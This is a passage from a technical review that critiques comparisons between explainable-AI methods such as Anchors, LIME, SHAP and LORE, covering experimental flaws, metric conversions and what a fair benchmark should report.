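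In the main version, called COP, the solver counts two kinds of mistake: inputs that satisfy the rule but get another class, and inputs that get the original class without satisfying the rule. COP therefore looks for conditions that are sufficient and, as far as possible, necessary. A faster version, called SAT, counts only the first kind of mistake.

The method comes with a guarantee. For $d$ features, the rule's expected error is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest loss that any rule of this length can achieve, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the sample size $m$ satisfies:

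$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(k\ln d+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

With five conditions, 60 features and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 takes about 4,800 model calls. The experiments used 1,000, which guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.22. The guarantee applies to the average over many inputs, so an individual rule can be much worse.

Koriche and colleagues compared the methods on 25 datasets. They divided each numerical column into three ranges, trained a neural network on each dataset and explained 100 predictions. The error in the table is one minus the precision of rules with up to five conditions.

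| Data | COP | SAT | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| COMPAS | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Income | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Credit approval | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Nomao | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

COP had a lower error than Anchors on all 25 datasets. Anchors beat SAT on only one, Nomao. Anchors was much faster than COP, taking less than a second per explanation, while COP used nearly all of its 60-second limit on 16 datasets.

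A weaker search alone cannot explain Anchors' large errors. A rule with an error of 0.97 almost always gives the wrong class, which an anchor with a precision of 0.95 could not do on Anchors' own copies of the input. Koriche and colleagues explain that Anchors' rules sometimes predicted a different class from the one the black box gave the input. But an anchor by definition predicts the input's own class, so this points to a mismatch in how they connected the software to the data. If all the credit-approval rules had the wrong class attached, correcting it would reduce the error from 0.97 to 0.03, below COP's 0.12.

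A second problem is that the researchers measured error on random strings of zeros and ones, with every string equally likely. A column with three ranges appears to take up three digits, exactly one of which should be 1. A random string meets this requirement 3/8 of the time for one column, but only about 2% of the time for all four columns of the iris data. The other 98% of the strings describe flowers with at least one measurement, such as petal length, that falls in several ranges at once or in none.

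COP chooses its rules to fit inputs of this kind. Anchors normally fills the columns outside a rule with values from real rows, and a rule that is precise on the resulting copies may not be precise on impossible flowers.

The settings are also doubtful. Koriche and colleagues say they followed the recommended defaults, but report a tolerance of 99% and a precision of 99.5%. The Anchors paper used a tolerance of 0.1 and a precision threshold of 0.95. If the software ran with a tolerance of 0.99, KL-LUCB would accept almost any candidate after its first few samples.

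In this set-up, a solver found short rules that made far fewer mistakes than those Anchors produced, but the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be on real records with Anchors configured correctly. COP's rules are also less precise than people used to anchors might expect, since their error was 0.05 or less on only three of the 25 datasets.

### Rules for whole clusters

Some newer explainers do a different job from their baseline. Clustering algorithms sort records into groups without labels, so analysts have to work out what the members of each group have in common. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) presents a tool that describes each cluster with a short rule. The tool finds combinations of conditions that at least 80% of the cluster's records satisfy, and discards a combination if more than 30% of the records it matches belong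 to other clusters.

In one example, 92% of the people in a cluster were between 16 and 35 and had a middling level of education. Of all the people who fitted that description, 4% belonged to other clusters.

Anchors needs a classifier to query, so Ofek trained boosted trees to predict each record's cluster. Anchors then explained individual records, and the comparison used a sample of 20 rules per cluster. The score for a rule was the average of three numbers:

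$$\mathrm{QSE}=\frac{\text{cluster coverage}+(1-\text{separation error})+\text{conciseness}}{3}$$

Cluster coverage is the share of a cluster's records that satisfy the rule. Separation error is the share of records satisfying the rule that belong to other clusters. Conciseness is one divided by the number of conditions in the rule. Only the best rule for each cluster counted. Over 98 clusterings of 19 datasets, Cluster-Explorer averaged 0.84, compared with 0.58 for a simple decision tree and 0.35 for Anchors.

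The score suits rules that describe a whole cluster. The example above gets $(0.92+0.96+0.5)/3\approx0.79$. An anchor with three conditions that is right 95% of the time but covers a tenth of the cluster gets only 0.46, although it is the kind of rule Anchors is designed to find for a single record.

Even so, 0.35 is surprisingly low. If Anchors' best rules had a separation error of 0.05, their coverage and conciseness would have to add up to 0.10, which would take rules of at least ten conditions. More probably, many anchors were imprecise on the real records, or some clusters had no usable rule. Part of the error may come from the boosted trees, because an anchor describes the trees' predictions, not the clustering.

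Selecting the 20 rules with SP-Anchor might have helped a little, but covering a cluster with several rules together would still not count toward the score. Ofek also asked 12 people to rate the explanations but left out Anchors because of its low scores, so there are no human ratings for this comparison.

Cluster-Explorer is the better tool for summarizing a cluster. It took 56 seconds per clustering on average, while Anchors often took more than 20 minutes. But this comparison doesn't show which method better explains a single prediction.

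### Turning rules into weights, and weights into rules

Many measures work for only one form of explanation. To include both LIME and Anchors, researchers have to convert one method's explanations into the other's form, and the conversion can determine the result.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine LIME, SHAP and Anchors into a single ranking of features. Anchors doesn't rank features, so they give each feature $i$ a weight equal to the share of the data that its condition excludes:

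$$C_i=1-\frac{n_i}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $n_i$ is the number that satisfy the condition. In a table of 1,000 people, a condition true of 50 people gets a weight of 0.95, and one true of 600 gets 0.40. Features the rule doesn't mention get a weight of 0.

These weights measure how rare a condition is, which can be very different from how much it affects the model's prediction. If a common condition raises a rule's precision from 0.50 to 0.93, and a rare one then raises it from 0.93 to 0.95, the conversion ranks the rare condition first.

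Chatterjee and colleagues compared the three methods and their combination on five datasets, with five or ten predictions from each. Anchors came first or second on simplicity in nearly every comparison. Their simplicity measure, for which lower is better, uses only each feature's rank $R_i$:

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{R_i}\right)\log(d+1)\,\bigl(1+0.5\,\mathrm{std}(R)\bigr)$$

If no features are tied, the ranks are the numbers from 1 to $d$ in some order, so the measure has the same value for every explanation. With 20 features, that value is 42.5. An anchor with three conditions leaves the other 17 features tied at zero, and if they share their average rank, the measure falls to 27.6. Anchors therefore does well on simplicity largely because it gives zero to every feature outside the rule.

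The faithfulness test compared each feature's rank with the effect of replacing its value, and its results were less consistent. Anchors tied for first place on one credit dataset and came last on the breast cancer data. On another credit dataset, Anchors' average rank was 3.0 in one run and 2.2 in another, while LIME's was 1.9 and 2.5. The runs combined the three methods differently, but this doesn't change Anchors or LIME themselves. Each run covered ten predictions, so chance probably accounts for much of the change.

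LIME's weights don't define where an explanation applies, so researchers must set a boundary before they can measure coverage. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who relied on LIME only above a tuned probability threshold. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) instead converts the weights into rules about parts of a time series.

In that study, the rules converted from LIME and the anchors had the same median confidence, 0.88. Median coverage was 0.20 for Anchors and 0.12 for LIME. Neither confidence nor coverage differed significantly over ten pairs of results, but ten pairs are too few to show that the methods are equal. The coverage of the LIME rules also depends on how PHAR sets their boundaries, so a different conversion could change which method has higher coverage.

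LIME and SHAP both produce weights, but comparing them may still require a conversion. SHAP doesn't fit a surrogate that can make predictions, so Bodria and colleagues measured its fidelity by training a classifier on the sum of its values. SHAP scored between 0.61 and 0.91, below LIME in every case, but the added classifier may be partly responsible.

LIME also did well against the two other methods in *ProfileXAI* (2025), a system that presents explanations as text for different kinds of readers. On tabular data, LIME's weights matched the model's behaviour best, with an infidelity of about 0.08 to 0.30. Anchors gave the shortest explanations, using three or four features where LIME used four or five.

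### Explainers for text and language models

For text, recent research mostly extends LIME and Anchors, so the originals are the natural baselines. MAnchors, by Yu and colleagues, reuses earlier rules to speed up Anchors, and Liu and colleagues run LIME on a cheap language model to explain an expensive one. Both methods aim to reproduce the original explanations with fewer calls to the model being explained, so neither corrects the faults in those explanations. For example, if LIME's linear formula can't represent "not bad", fitting it to a cheaper model doesn't help.

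*LIME-LLM* replaces the broken sentences that LIME creates by deleting words with fluent rewrites. This makes the two methods harder to compare, because each method's formula should predict the model's output better on the kind of text it was fitted to. A fair test would score both formulas on both kinds of text, and on real sentences that neither method generated.

The choice of test matters even when two explanations contain the same words. A common test deletes the words that an explanation lists and measures how far the probability falls. Another keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction survives. The invented model for "This movie is not bad", which gives the full sentence a probability of 0.9, shows how these tests can disagree:

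| Words in the explanation | Probability after deleting them | Probability with the other of "not" and "bad" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.6 | 0.9 (neither deleted) |

A LIME explanation cut to its top word, "not", looks excellent on the deletion test because removing that word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.1. The correct anchor looks poor because the model still predicts "positive" after both of its words are removed. Deletion tests whether words are necessary, but an anchor's words are only meant to be sufficient. On the second test, the anchor is perfect and the single word fails.

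### What a fair comparison has to report

Six things besides the quality of an explainer can change its score:

- **Model calls.** More samples usually give steadier weights and more reliable rules, so both methods should have the same budget, or the paper should report what each one used.
- **Perturbation distribution.** A method has an advantage if the test inputs resemble the ones it used to build its explanations.
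- **Discretisation.** Anchors can't find a precise rule if the boundaries of the value ranges are in the wrong places.
- **Explanation length.** Extra conditions can raise precision but reduce coverage. The unit matters too: in *ProfileXAI*, Anchors used the fewest features, but on one dataset LIME produced the shortest texts for readers who were not engineers.
- **The threshold $\tau$ and the chance of error $\delta$.** These determine how precise an anchor has to be and how much evidence it needs.
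- **Repeated runs.** Both LIME and Anchors sample at random, so a single run may be lucky or unlucky.

The comparison between MAnchors and Anchors meets most of these conditions. Both methods explained the same models with the same $\tau$ and $\delta$, and Yu and colleagues report the samples saved and the changes in coverage and length. Such a comparison is easier to set up between two versions of one search than between rival methods. Among the comparisons of rival methods, Amoukou and Brunel's comes closest to meeting the conditions, while the one by Koriche and colleagues falls well short.

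| | Amoukou and Brunel | Koriche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | not given | 1,000 for the solver, not given for Anchors |
| Test inputs | real held-out records | random strings, mostly impossible |
| Value ranges | fixed in advance for Anchors only | three per column |
| Length | average, spread and maximum | tested from one to seven conditions |
| Precision setting | 0.9 for sufficient rules, not given for Anchors | 99.5% for Anchors, none for the solver |
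| Repeated runs | 50 versions of each of 100 records | none reported |

The missing threshold limits what we can conclude from Amoukou and Brunel's comparison. If Anchors ran at its usual 0.95 and the new method at 0.9, Anchors had to meet a higher average precision, which tends to produce longer and narrower rules. But the new method had to meet its lower threshold at every point, which tends to make its own rules longer and narrower. Running both methods at several thresholds and plotting coverage against achieved precision would show which covers more at the same precision.

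### Which advantages hold up

The best-supported criticism of Anchors is that its rules for tabular data vary from run to run. Guidotti and colleagues explained each input ten times and measured how much the rules' features overlapped, from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets. LORE scored higher than Anchors on every dataset and model. The gap was largest for a support vector machine on German credit, where LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32. For the same kind of model on COMPAS, LORE scored 0.71 and Anchors 0.70.

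Amoukou and Brunel found that Anchors' rules were less stable than those from their own method. They added slight noise to each record 50 times and counted the different rules each method produced. Anchors averaged 10 on COMPAS, 7 on the health survey and 14 on the employee data, while their method averaged between 1.1 and 1.5. On COMPAS, Anchors produced about seven different rules even without noise, so most of the variation there came from its own sampling.

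Chatterjee and colleagues also ranked Anchors last for stability on nearly every dataset, but their method of converting rules into weights exaggerates the instability. With 20 features, if a rule with one condition switches to a different feature, the correlation between the old and new weights drops from 1 to about −0.05. A LIME explanation that lists many features changes much less when one of them is replaced.

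Variation between rules doesn't make them wrong, because a confident prediction may have several short rules that are all precise.

LORE's advantage in stability depends on the measure. Bodria and colleagues compared explanations of similar inputs instead of repeated explanations of one input, and divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Lower scores mean more stable explanations. On the German credit dataset, the average scores were 622 to 757 for LORE, 101 to 124 for Anchors and 2 to 26 for LIME. A decision tree can produce nearly the same rule on every run and still switch to a different path when the input changes slightly. The scores also depend on how the researchers turned rules into vectors, so LORE isn't necessarily six times less stable than Anchors.

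LIME's speed is a clearer advantage. In the same benchmark, explaining an XGBoost prediction on the income data took about 0.1 seconds with LIME, 5 with Anchors and 50 with LORE. On the German credit data, the times were 0.03, 2 and 4 seconds. Anchors would probably have taken longer with a precision threshold of 0.95.

Anchors can also run out of time on long inputs. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) tested it on records of processes such as help-desk requests, with a limit of 600 seconds per explanation. On the two datasets with the longest records, Anchors returned no explanation for most inputs. The paper's own networks, which learn to produce an explanation along with each prediction, always returned one and were several orders of magnitude faster. Their explanations also passed a check that the listed features were sufficient for the prediction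 more often than those from Anchors.

But Anchors explained ordinary networks, while the new method requires a network trained to explain itself. An organisation that already uses an ordinary network would have to replace it to get these faster explanations, and couldn't use them to find out why the old network made a particular decision.
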